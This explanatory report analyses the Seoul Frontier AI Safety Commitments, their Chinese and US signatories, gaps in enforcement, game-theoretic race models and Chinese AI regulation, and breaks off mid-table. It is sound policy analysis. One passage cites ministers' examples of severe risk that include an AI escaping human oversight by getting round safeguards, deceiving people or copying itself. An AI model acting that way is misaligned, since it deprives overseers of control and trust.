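# Chinese and US AI Companies in One Frontier Safety Pledge: The Seoul Commitments Across Two Regulatory Systems

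## The Seoul commitments: who signed and what they promised

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises by AI developers about the most serious risks of their most advanced systems. Sixteen companies agreed to them on 21 May 2024 at a summit co-hosted by the United Kingdom and South Korea, and they are usually called the Seoul commitments after the host city. Four more companies joined in February 2025. The 20 signatories include the main US laboratories, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and three Chinese developers: MiniMax, 01.AI and Zhipu, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models and goes by Z.ai abroad.

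Every signatory promised to publish a document on how it tests its models for severe risks, what level of risk it would refuse to accept, and what it would do if a model reached that level. In the extreme case, it would stop work on the model. The promises have no legal force. In *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), the law firm Freshfields nevertheless called the participation of both Chinese and US companies particularly significant, because both countries have strong AI industries and regulate technology differently.

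### Basic terms

The companies define frontier AI as general-purpose models that can handle many kinds of task and that match or surpass the most advanced models in existence. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI governance documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), limits every numbered promise to such models. A model that was at the frontier in May 2024 has since fallen behind it, and a developer whose best model trails the leaders could argue that none of its models are covered. Nobody is responsible for settling that argument. Six months earlier, governments had used a broader definition in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It also covered specialised systems that could cause harm, which would include, for instance, a tool for designing viruses.

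The companies do not define a severe risk. Ministers who met in Seoul the next day came closest to a definition by giving examples in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). One is a model that gives terrorists or other non-state groups real help with chemical or biological weapons. Another is a model that escapes human oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers did not include cyberattacks among their examples, although governments at Bletchley had named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern.

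A threshold is a level of capability or risk that a company sets in advance. Beyond that level, the company considers a model intolerable unless the danger is reduced. For example, a company might decide not to tolerate a model that gives a novice substantial help in producing a biological weapon. Measures that reduce the danger are called mitigations, and they range from training a model to refuse certain requests to guarding the computers that store it.

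A safety framework is a document that sets out a company's tests, thresholds and mitigations, and who inside the company decides. METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models, compared these documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It reports that companies began publishing them in September 2023, eight months before Seoul.

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch for misuse, block users and withdraw the model. It gives up that control if it releases open weights, which anyone can download, because it cannot recall the copies. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that releases its weights and has not signed the Seoul commitments, addressed this risk in a policy of 3 December 2026. Liu (2026) reported in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*,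 for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that for every model it plans to release openly, DeepSeek now runs tests without the safety filters of its own online service, because the downloaded weights do not include those filters.

The Seoul signatories include companies that release their model weights openly and companies that keep them closed, and the open developers are not all Chinese. In the UK government's press release announcing the pledge, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Meta's Nick Clegg drew attention to the openly available Llama 3, and Najwa Aaraj of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute repeated that the institute would open its models. The signatories promised to protect unreleased weights but agreed no separate rule on when to release them.

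### From Bletchley to Seoul

The pledge came out of a series of summits that Britain started. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, invited governments and companies to Bletchley Park in November 2023 to discuss frontier AI. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), hawks in Sunak's Conservative Party opposed inviting China, his team thought an agreement without China would mean far less, and it was uncertain whether Beijing would accept. China sent a delegation, and the UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union. They resolved to build policies on AI risk in their own countries and accepted that these might differ with national circumstances and legal systems. The companies' pledge of May 2024 takes much the same approach.

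The British and South Korean governments wanted the developers themselves to make promises for Seoul. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each already adopted a safety framework, and Ritchie and colleagues trace the commitments to those three documents. Any Chinese company that signed would therefore be taking on a form of self-regulation that its US competitors had devised.

Singer (2025), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the creators of the commitments approached Chinese firms before the summit, once they saw that the pledge needed developers from the world's second AI power. Only Zhipu signed, which at the time ranked third among Chinese suppliers of language models to businesses. Singer warns against putting the others' absence down to a lack of interest, but he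 does not report what any of them answered. A pledge that Chinese companies later made at home put less stress on red lines, and Singer guesses that fixed limits may have looked too restrictive while Beijing was trying to show that it welcomed AI, after an earlier crackdown on technology firms. The same worry could have kept companies away from Seoul, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

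In its press release, the UK government stressed that companies "including from China and the UAE" had promised to hold back dangerous models. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, spoke of aligning AI with human values and ethical standards. Neither he nor the executives quoted from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon mentioned thresholds or halting a model. The people who welcomed those parts of the pledge were outsiders: Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher, praised the promise to halt models, Beth Barnes of METR praised the red lines, and Zeng Yi, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, praised the thresholds.

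China's government committed to less than Zhipu did. The summit consisted of a video meeting of leaders on 21 May and a meeting of ministers in Seoul on 22 May. The organisers invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from CSIS, a Washington think tank. There, 27 countries and the European Union signed the ministerial statement. China took part in the talks but did not sign, The Independent reported. The UK government, which co-hosted the summit, was more diplomatic in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*, noting that Chinese officials, academics and companies had attended in person and that Britain looked forward to "continued engagement". None of these accounts explains why China did not sign.

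Ritchie and colleagues add that China also refrained from signing the Seoul Declaration. But that was the leaders' text, and China was not invited to the leaders' meeting, so not signing the ministerial statement is the better sign of Chinese reserve. The ministerial statement was also the document with practical consequences for the companies. The ministers planned to work with developers to identify shared thresholds for severe risk, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Zhipu's government was not part of this plan, unlike that of the US signatories.

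### The 20 signatories

MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, reported that the UK government added four companies to the list of signatories on its website on Friday 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. The UK technology ministry did not answer MLex's request for comment. Of the four, MiniMax builds multimodal models and chatbots that play characters. 01.AI, founded by the investor and former Google executive Kai-Fu Lee, specialises in open models. Nvidia mainly designs AI chips, and Magic is a Californian start-up that automates programming. Read literally, the commitments gave the four companies until the summit to publish a safety framework.

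| Headquarters | Signed on 21 May 2024 | Joined on 7 February 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia | 11 |
| China | Zhipu | MiniMax, 01.AI | 3 |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | none | 2 |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | none | 2 |
| Canada | Cohere | none | 1 |
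| France | Mistral AI | none | 1 |

As of June 2026, the official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), had last been updated on 7 February 2025. It does not list DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu or Moonshot (the developer of the Kimi models) as signatories. Four of these companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba, had models at or near the frontier, according to Singer's January 2025 survey of Chinese models. Several of these companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance's cloud business, instead signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, a domestic pledge of December 2024.

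Alibaba and Tencent are indirectly connected to the Seoul list because both have invested in Zhipu and MiniMax. But a signature covers only the organisation that gave it, so the pledge does not cover Alibaba's Qwen models or Tencent's Hunyuan models. The UK government described the original 16 signatories as "the most significant AI technology companies around the world", which was roughly true of the United States but plainly not true of China. The pledge has 11 US signatories and three Chinese ones, and it has never covered most of the Chinese frontier.

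### The eight commitments

In the preamble, the companies undertake to publish their safety frameworks by the French summit. They also affirm practices that many of them had accepted before, for instance in the voluntary commitments that US companies gave the White House in 2023. These include red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), protecting unreleased weights against hackers and disloyal staff, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, helping users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and reporting publicly what a model can and cannot do. Eight numbered commitments follow, grouped under three "outcomes": managing risk (I to V), accountability (VI) and transparency (VII and VIII).

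Under Commitment I, a company assesses the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It considers what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it, and how well the safeguards work against foreseeable misuse. Where appropriate, it should also take account of outside evaluations, such as those by independent testers, the company's home government, and other bodies that this government approves.

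Under commitment II, the company sets its thresholds and checks whether a model has crossed them or is close to doing so. It should set them with input from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate", and they should fit any relevant international agreements to which that government belongs. The company must explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations it would find intolerable. It may define them by a model's capabilities, estimated risk, existing safeguards, how the model is deployed, or other factors, as long as it is possible to tell whether a model has crossed them.

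Under Commitment III, each company sets out how it will choose and apply mitigations to keep risks within its thresholds, such as changing the model's behaviour or tightening security around unreleased weights.

In Commitment IV, the central part of the pledge, each company promises to set out in advance what it will do if a model reaches or passes a threshold. It also promises to continue developing and deploying the model only if it judges that the risk remaining after mitigations would stay below that threshold. If no mitigation can achieve that, the signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

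The promise covers development as well as release, so a company that shelved a launch but kept training the same dangerous model in private would break it. That makes it stricter than the summary that Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, gave at the end of the summit, when she spoke of thresholds beyond which companies "won't release their models". A signatory whose model is over the threshold also has to stop whatever its rivals do, even if a competitor in another country is about to release something just as dangerous. However, the company itself makes every judgement on which the duty depends: how large the risk is, how far the mitigations lower it, and whether anything more would help.

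In commitment V the companies promise to keep investing in their ability to carry out the earlier commitments, to check whether their mitigations remain adequate, and to contribute to emerging best practice and international standards. In commitment VI they promise to supervise their own compliance with the first five by giving specific people inside the company the responsibility and resources to meet them.

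Commitments VII and VIII cover disclosure. Under VII, a signatory reports publicly on how it is carrying out commitments I to VI. It may withhold information if disclosure would increase risk, or if revealing commercial secrets would do harm disproportionate to the benefit to society. It should still share the withheld details with trusted actors, including its home government or a body that government appoints, again "as appropriate". Under VIII, it explains "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public help assess its models, its framework and its adherence to that framework, so a company that consults nobody can comply by publicly saying so.

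### Room for different legal systems

China and the United States regulate AI developers very differently, so to write detailed common rules, the drafters would have had to choose one approach or negotiate a compromise. They avoided this mostly by leaving the details to each company and the official role to its government.

A company's "home government" is the government of the country where it has its headquarters, which is China for Zhipu and the United States for OpenAI. The home government may evaluate models, approve other evaluators, comment on thresholds and receive information that the public does not see. Home governments are only one example of a trusted actor, so companies may involve others as well. A Chinese company could in principle show its test results to a British institute, but the pledge does not require it to. Likewise, a US signatory does not have to give the Chinese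 government anything beyond what it publishes. This arrangement keeps the pledge from conflicting with companies' own secrecy and security laws. It also allows companies to withhold the most sensitive evidence about a model from foreign governments, which might most want to see it, without breaching the pledge.

The preamble also provides that the signatories' approaches to commitments I to VIII "may evolve in the future" because the science is young. A company that changes its approach must publicly explain why. This allows a Chinese company to adapt its framework to a new Chinese rule, and a US company to adapt to a change of administration.

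Suppose, for example, two signatories, one in California and one in Beijing, both worry that a model could break into company networks without human help. They use the same test of 20 simulated networks, and each company's new model gains control of eight.

The Californian company set its threshold at five networks. It published the figure with its reasons, gave an example of an attack that it would find intolerable, and took advice from a US government agency. Its model has now crossed that threshold. The company trains the model to refuse requests for help with such attacks and screens its customers, but testers can still get round both measures, so it abandons the model, as commitment IV requires.

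The Beijing company had set its threshold at 12. According to its published reasoning, defenders can use the same model to find and fix weaknesses, so a moderate level of skill does more good than harm. It also took advice from a Chinese ministry. Its model is below the threshold, and the company releases the weights.

Both companies have done what they promised, but anyone, including an attacker in California, can now download a model as capable as the one the Californian company gave up. The outcome would be the same if the two cities were exchanged, because the text does not favour either country's practice.

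Suppose the Beijing company's next model takes over 14 networks, and the company responds by raising its threshold to 16 and publishing its reasons. The preamble seems to allow this. A critic could answer that commitment IV refers to "pre-defined thresholds", and that a threshold changed after the test result is no longer pre-defined. The critic's reading would better fit the spirit of the commitments, but no one has the authority to settle the dispute, and the Californian company could have done the same when its own model reached eight.

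Real thresholds would be harder to compare than these, since companies need not use the same measure. DeepSeek, which is not a signatory, used a different kind of measure in its December 2026 policy. As Liu describes it, the company sorts its new models into three tiers by comparing them with other developers' models. The lowest tier is for models less capable in a given risk area than the strongest open-weight model, the middle tier is for models that match or beat that model, and the top tier is for models that reach the level of the leading closed models. Each higher tier requires a stricter review before release. Unlike a fixed test score, these thresholds shift whenever a competitor releases a better model, so it would be hard to tell whether a company using them was more cautious than one using fixed scores.

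Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons have somewhat less room to diverge, because Commitment II ties thresholds to international agreements and both the United States and China belong to the conventions that ban those weapons. The ministers in Seoul also cited those conventions. They cited no such agreement for cyberattacks, so companies setting thresholds there have little to go on besides their own judgement and their governments' advice.

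A company would breach the commitments if it published no threshold, published one too vague for any test to show that a model had crossed it, or released a model it knew to be over its own threshold. The signatories have agreed to be consistent with what they publish. In his statement for the announcement, Zeng Yi went further and argued that thresholds need to be "interoperable", so that safety at one company also protects people elsewhere. The eight commitments don't require companies to make their thresholds interoperable.

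### What the text lacks

The most obvious gap in the commitments is the lack of common thresholds. The ministers' plan to identify some, made without China, was an attempt to fill it. The commitments also lack verification. They don't allow inspectors to visit signatories or require an outside body to confirm test results, and a company that has outside evaluations only has to consider them. They include no penalty for breaking a promise, no complaints procedure, no end date and no terms for leaving.

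The pledge has no secretariat. The British government lists the signatories on a web page but has no stated duty to ask them about their progress. Finding out which of them had published a framework was left to outsiders such as METR, which counted 12 in December 2025.

These gaps drew criticism at once, partly because an earlier promise appeared to be largely unfulfilled. At Bletchley, four major developers had agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cited a Politico report from the month before Seoul that three of the four had yet to give that access. When the magazine asked the UK technology ministry whether voluntary promises were enough, and when it would push for mandatory ones, the ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective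 Altruism Forum, complained that people gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google credit for having safety frameworks while paying almost no attention to what the documents contained or whether the companies followed them. If three of the most closely watched laboratories received so little scrutiny, a less familiar company in Beijing or Abu Dhabi was unlikely to receive more.

Supporters of the pledge did not claim that it could enforce itself. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, expected it to speed up the creation of shared standards and to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. The public can only do that if companies publish specific enough information. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, saw the pledge as a foundation for "concrete domestic regulation", and Bengio thought that other regulatory measures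 would obviously have to accompany it. In Hendrycks's and Bengio's view, enforcement would have to come from governments, which for most signatories means Washington or Beijing.

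## Why a promise shared by Chinese and US developers might matter

Nobody can enforce the Seoul commitments, so having both Chinese and US signatories can matter only if it changes what developers choose to do. The argument that it does has four premises: severe harms from AI cross borders, a careful developer falls behind careless rivals, a promise made by both sides changes what each expects of the other, and companies can make such a promise when their governments cannot. There are serious objections to all four.

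### Harms that cross borders

If a model helps someone make a dangerous virus, the outbreak can reach the developer's own country wherever the user lives. A US company therefore has an interest in how carefully a Beijing company tests its models, and vice versa. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all economically useful work. It treats losing control of superintelligence as a public harm that falls on both the developer and its rival.

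Countries may not suffer equally from unsafe AI or fear the same outcomes. Katzke and Futerman (2024) list three dangers of a race to superintelligence: war between great powers, loss of control, and the undermining of liberal democracy. The Chinese government has little reason to see the last as a loss. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the US research institute RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) concede that one country may be better than another at shifting the harm from an unsafe system onto others. The premise that countries share the danger holds best for biological weapons and loss of control.

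### The cost of caution

A developer that spends three extra months on testing gives its rivals three months to catch up. If it abandons a model, as commitment IV can require, it loses most of what it invested. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can stand in for human thinking at most tasks. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms leads them to put a larger share into speed and makes a catastrophe more likely. Beyond a certain number of firms, they all race even though each can expect to be worse off for reaching AGI.

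People in US politics often make this argument about China. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which responded to an October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence by arguing that a US pause would give China an enormous advantage. The institute pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, had just announced a roadmap towards superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

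Being first may be less of an advantage than this suggests. Abraham and colleagues note that a laggard can benefit from the leader's work, and that haste could cause accidents that turn the public against a developer and slow it down. Most of what the Seoul signatories promised is also fairly easy to do, such as publishing a framework or making someone responsible for it. Giving up a finished model is harder, and a developer's beliefs about its rivals are likely to matter most in that decision.

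### What a signature tells a rival

If OpenAI expects Chinese developers to release whatever they build, it has less reason to hold back a dangerous model, because they would release a similar one anyway. A Chinese developer can reason the same way about OpenAI. When both sign the same text, each has some reason to expect restraint from the other, and each can cite a public document if the other does not hold back.

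However, a promise that nobody checks reveals little about the company that signs it, because a reckless company can sign as easily as a careful one. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a 2025 commentary, called compliance with the pledge patchy worldwide and reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled it. A US competitor who knew this would have been unwise to rely on their signatures. A signatory's safety framework could be more informative, since outsiders can compare a specific threshold with the models the company later releases.

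### Companies ahead of their governments

According to Singer, by January 2025 the Chinese and US governments had agreed on little about frontier AI except that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Freshfields noted that most of the Seoul summit's government statements were backed mainly by Western-allied democracies, whereas the companies' pledge also included Chinese developers. Singer hoped that companies could put up "temporary scaffolding" until governments built something permanent. This has some precedent in China, where a joint industry pledge and recommendations from 2019 and 2020 became the basis for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

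But Zhipu was not China's leading developer, and US laboratories could learn almost nothing from its signature about what Alibaba or DeepSeek would do. If a single careless developer can cause a disaster, a promise from Zhipu alone removes only a small part of the danger.

It is also unclear how freely a Chinese company can agree to something its government has not endorsed. Singer points out that Chinese industry has more explicit ties to the state than Western industry, and he thinks state backing gives extra weight to the pledge Chinese companies made at home. No one has reported such backing for Zhipu's Seoul signature.

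### A game with two developers

A small game with invented numbers shows when a shared promise could work. Two developers, one in China and one in the US, each have a new model. Each can check the model, which means testing it and holding it back if it is too dangerous, or rush it out. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. The table gives the value of each outcome to a developer, including its profits and its share of any harm.

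| The developer's choice | Rival checks | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Check | 4 | 0 |
| Rush, if a head start is worth little | 3 | 1 |
| Rush, if a head start is worth a lot | 5 | 1 |

Both developers do better if both check (a payoff of 4 each) than if both rush (1 each). Whether each should check or rush depends on how much a head start over a rival that checks is worth.

Suppose a head start is worth little, so that a developer gets 3 by rushing when its rival checks and 1 when both rush. Checking brings 4 if the rival also checks and 0 if it rushes. Game theorists call this a coordination game. If p is the chance that the rival checks, checking is worth 4p on average and rushing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so checking is at least as good when p is one half or more. A developer that puts p at 40 per cent does better to rush (1.8 against 1.6). If a shared pledge raised its estimate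 to 60 per cent, it would do better to check (2.4 against 2.2), so the pledge would change its behaviour without any threat of punishment.

Now suppose a head start is so valuable that rushing past a careful rival brings 5. Rushing is then worth 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, which is always 1 more than checking. Even a developer that is certain its rival will check does better to rush, so both rush and get 1 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone does nothing to solve it. People who say "if we don't build it, they will" are assuming that the AI race has this structure. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes that assumption.

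Even in the coordination game, a bare promise doesn't show that a developer plans to check. A developer that secretly plans to rush gets 3 if its rival checks and 1 if its rival rushes. It therefore wants its rival to check, just as a careful developer does, and has the same reason to sign. A signature is evidence of a developer's plans only if signing or breaking the promise would be worse for a reckless developer than for a careful one.

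### Enforcement in one country or both

Penalties can change the result. Suppose a developer that rushes faces a penalty f, which could be a fine, a refused licence or lost contracts. When a head start is worth a lot, rushing then brings 5 − f against a careful rival and 1 − f against a careless one. If f is 1, checking is no worse than rushing whatever the rival does, and if f is larger, checking is better. These figures assume that the authorities catch every offender. If they catch only one in four, the penalty has to be four times as large.

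Suppose only one country penalises rushing, and sets the penalty at 2. Its developer checks. The foreign developer can count on that, so it rushes and gets 5 instead of 4. The developer facing the penalty gets 0, less than the 1 it would have got with no penalty in either country, and the dangerous model is still released. That developer would have a good argument against its own country's law, whether Chinese or American.

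When a head start is worth little, enforcement in one country is enough to get both developers to check. The foreign developer knows that its rival will check, and it does best to check as well, because its payoff is then 4 rather than 3. This holds only if the foreign developer believes that the other country enforces its law.

So unequal enforcement backfires only if getting ahead is valuable enough. In that case both countries need penalties, but not the same law. A Chinese licensing rule and a US liability rule could work equally well, as long as each imposes a penalty greater than 1 on its own developer specifically for releasing a dangerous model.

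### Which game are they playing?

Abraham and colleagues derive the same two games from a more general model of the United States and China. Each country chooses a normal or an accelerated path to AGI. The country that reaches it first receives A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c because the resulting AGI is riskier.

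A country that accelerates against a cautious rival raises its expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than the shared cost c, and in a coordination game if it is smaller. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is a quarter, the gain is 2. Both countries then race if the shared cost is 1, but if it is 3, mutual caution is stable, meaning that neither country would gain by abandoning it alone.

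Mutual racing is also stable, however great the harm, because the model assumes that one accelerating country exposes both to the full risk, so the other gains nothing by slowing down alone. Abraham and colleagues conclude that even if Washington and Beijing agreed about the danger, they would still need a way to verify each other's conduct. The model is very simple. It assumes two identical countries with identical beliefs, the certain arrival of AGI, and governments that decide how fast their companies work. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), treats the US–China race as a series of games and also finds that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

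Roussel and colleagues assume instead that a state can reduce the danger by pausing alone. In their model, a state that pauses and still reaches superintelligence first does so safely, while one that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas imply that a joint pause becomes stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. At about 8.9 times, each state would pause even if the other raced. Between those figures, the outcome depends on trust, and a credible shared promise could lead both states to pause.

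In Roussel and colleagues' model, another possible outcome when one state is well ahead is that the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. US restraint could therefore tempt a Chinese developer to rush, or the reverse if China led. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a pause more likely. Most of their evidence is open letters, polls of Americans, and steps taken by Western governments, so it is of little use for judging whether Beijing shares that fear.

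### More teams and more information

Many of these models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The model also includes the teams' level of enmity, e, where 0 means they do not mind who wins and 1 means they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

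If no team knows how capable any team is, itself included, each of the n teams in the model chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the enmity between teams. Let μ be 1, so that dropping all precautions helps a team as much as moving from the weakest possible capability to the strongest. Two bitter enemies (e = 1) then run a 50 per cent risk of disaster, and five run an 80 per cent risk. If the two enemies halve their enmity, the risk disappears. A joint pledge might likewise lower the risk by reducing enmity if it built some trust between US and Chinese developers. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between nations and agreeing on common aims.

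The model's most surprising result is that information can be harmful. If two enemy teams know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. This is a possible objection to a pledge that asks companies to report publicly what their models can do, but the teams in this model choose only once. They can use the information to judge how close the race is, but they cannot later reward a rival's restraint or respond to its recklessness.

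### Promises backed by sanctions

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues added promises to a model of the race to develop AI in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021). In each round, a developer works either safely or unsafely, and working safely is slower and costs more. The developers play in pairs, and over time they tend to copy whoever does best.

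Without promises, the outcome depends on how likely an unsafe winner is to suffer a disaster. If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work, taking risks is best for everyone when that probability is below a third, and developers choose safety anyway when it is above about 78 per cent. Between those values, all of them would be better off working safely, but they end up working unsafely.

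Han and colleagues then let the two developers commit to safety beforehand. The commitment takes effect only if both agree. A developer that declines can take risks without punishment, but one that commits and then works unsafely is slowed down, either by its partner, which also loses some speed, or by an outside institution. In the simulations, this reduced unsafe work where safety was better for everyone, and left developers free to take risks where the danger was low. When punishing slowed the partner too much, some developers that committed and then ignored the commitment survived.

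This gives some support to voluntary pledges, but the Seoul commitments include only the voluntary part of the scheme, and no institution can punish both a Chinese and a US developer. The model also assumes that a partner always notices a violation and that a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk. It therefore leaves out cross-border harm, which is the main reason for wanting both countries in one pledge. Han and colleagues expect similar results with more than two developers, but did not test commitments among larger groups in this study.

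Timing adds to the temptation to cheat. In the race game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an unsafe choice moves a company forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and brings a larger reward in every round. Its only drawback is a higher chance of losing everything when the race ends. A company that considered only its next release would have no reason to keep its promise.

### Conditional commitments

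At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use this exchange to introduce the problem of conditional commitments, which are promises to hold back if competitors do the same.

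The Seoul commitments are unconditional, so a US company has the same obligations whether or not Chinese companies sign. But a Chinese signature affects how much of a competitive disadvantage the US company faces by keeping its promise, and therefore how likely it is to keep it. Some signatories later wrote conditional promises into their own frameworks, and under those, a rival's behaviour determines whether the company has any obligation.

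A conditional promise can work even in a prisoner's dilemma if the developers face it repeatedly. Suppose that every month they play the game in which a head start is worth a lot, and each month there is a 20 per cent chance that it is the last. Both promise to check until one of them catches the other rushing, and to rush from then on. A developer that always checks can expect 20 in total. One that rushes from the start gets 5 a month until its rival notices, and 1 a month after that. It can expect 19.8 in total if it stays hidden for six months and 20.8 if it stays hidden for seven, so it gains by cheating only if its rival takes at least seven months to notice.

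The threat of punishment works only if the developers don't know which month will be the last. If they did, both would rush in that month, because no punishment could follow. Knowing this, they would have nothing to lose by rushing in the month before, and so on back to the start. Abraham and colleagues add that the threat is weaker if AGI may arrive soon, because its arrival ends the game. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models an agreement between two states in which the speed of detection also matters. The state that breaks the agreement first has only about an even chance of winning the race that follows if the other side notices quickly, but its chance may be much higher if it can build up a large lead unseen.

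*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models mutual restraint between two firms that choose how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, measured as a share of the firms' top speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Progress raises a firm's own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. Pacing, in which both firms keep level with safety research, is stable if the disaster rate is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and racing is stable if the rate is at most (1 − g)α.

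In one of the paper's examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so these limits are 0.5 and 1. The disaster rate of 0.9 lies between them, and both racing and pacing are stable. When two firms are level, each gets a value, relative to its starting profits, of 0.40 if both pace and about 0.345 if both race. A leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never does gets slightly less, about 0.340. A firm that slows down alone therefore loses little here, but even a small loss can keep the firms stuck in a race that neither wants. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain.

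Secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a model can race ahead and build a lead before its rival responds. If the risk of disaster is low, pacing then fails however short the delay before the rival's response. At middling risk, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough, and at high enough risk it can survive any delay. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know how likely a disaster is, which no developer currently knows. They also count only lost profits as harm, and note that restraint would be easier if firms cared about the damage to everyone else.

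Transparency can't replace trust, though. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models a race in which a firm that stops can never restart, and each firm suspects its rival may be a type that never stops. If the suspicion is strong, both race until disaster strikes. If it is moderate, they may stop at once or race to disaster, and detecting a rival's stop faster can at first make matters worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. Many people in Washington and Beijing have similar suspicions about the other side, and a signature alone is unlikely to remove them.

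Conditional promises also have a loophole: if a promise applies only when every serious competitor makes it too, one developer that stays out releases all the others. In May 2024, a US company that had promised restraint only if its main Chinese competitors did the same would not have been bound, since neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek had signed the Seoul Commitments.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest having outside evaluators such as METR work inside the companies and track models before release, so that rivals learn of a breach sooner. The Seoul commitments allow this but do not require it. They also do not require signatories to show rivals or foreign governments what they withhold from the public. The US government may therefore learn about OpenAI's unreleased models, and the Chinese government about Zhipu's, without either company learning about the other's models, even though its own restraint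 depends on that information.

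## How China regulates AI developers

Chinese regulators write separate rules for particular AI technologies as problems appear, and they add standards and advisory documents. China has no single AI law. These texts contain most of what the government asks of the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments. A developer must control the content its product shows the public, use data lawfully, and register the product before launch. For severe risks, the government has so far mostly given advice rather than set requirements.

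### The binding rules

General laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information apply to AI as they do to other technology. In October 2025 China's legislature added a clause on AI, Article 20, to the Cybersecurity Law. It directs the state to support AI innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and safety supervision. The clause sets no detailed duties for companies, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, but it gives regulators a statutory basis for later rules.

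Government departments issue the measures that set out AI developers' detailed duties. The main department is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online services, data and AI.

| Subject of the rule | Date | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | In force 2022 | File the algorithm with the CAC; let users switch off personalised recommendations |
| Synthetic media ("deep synthesis") | In force 2023 | Verify users' real names; mark synthetic content |
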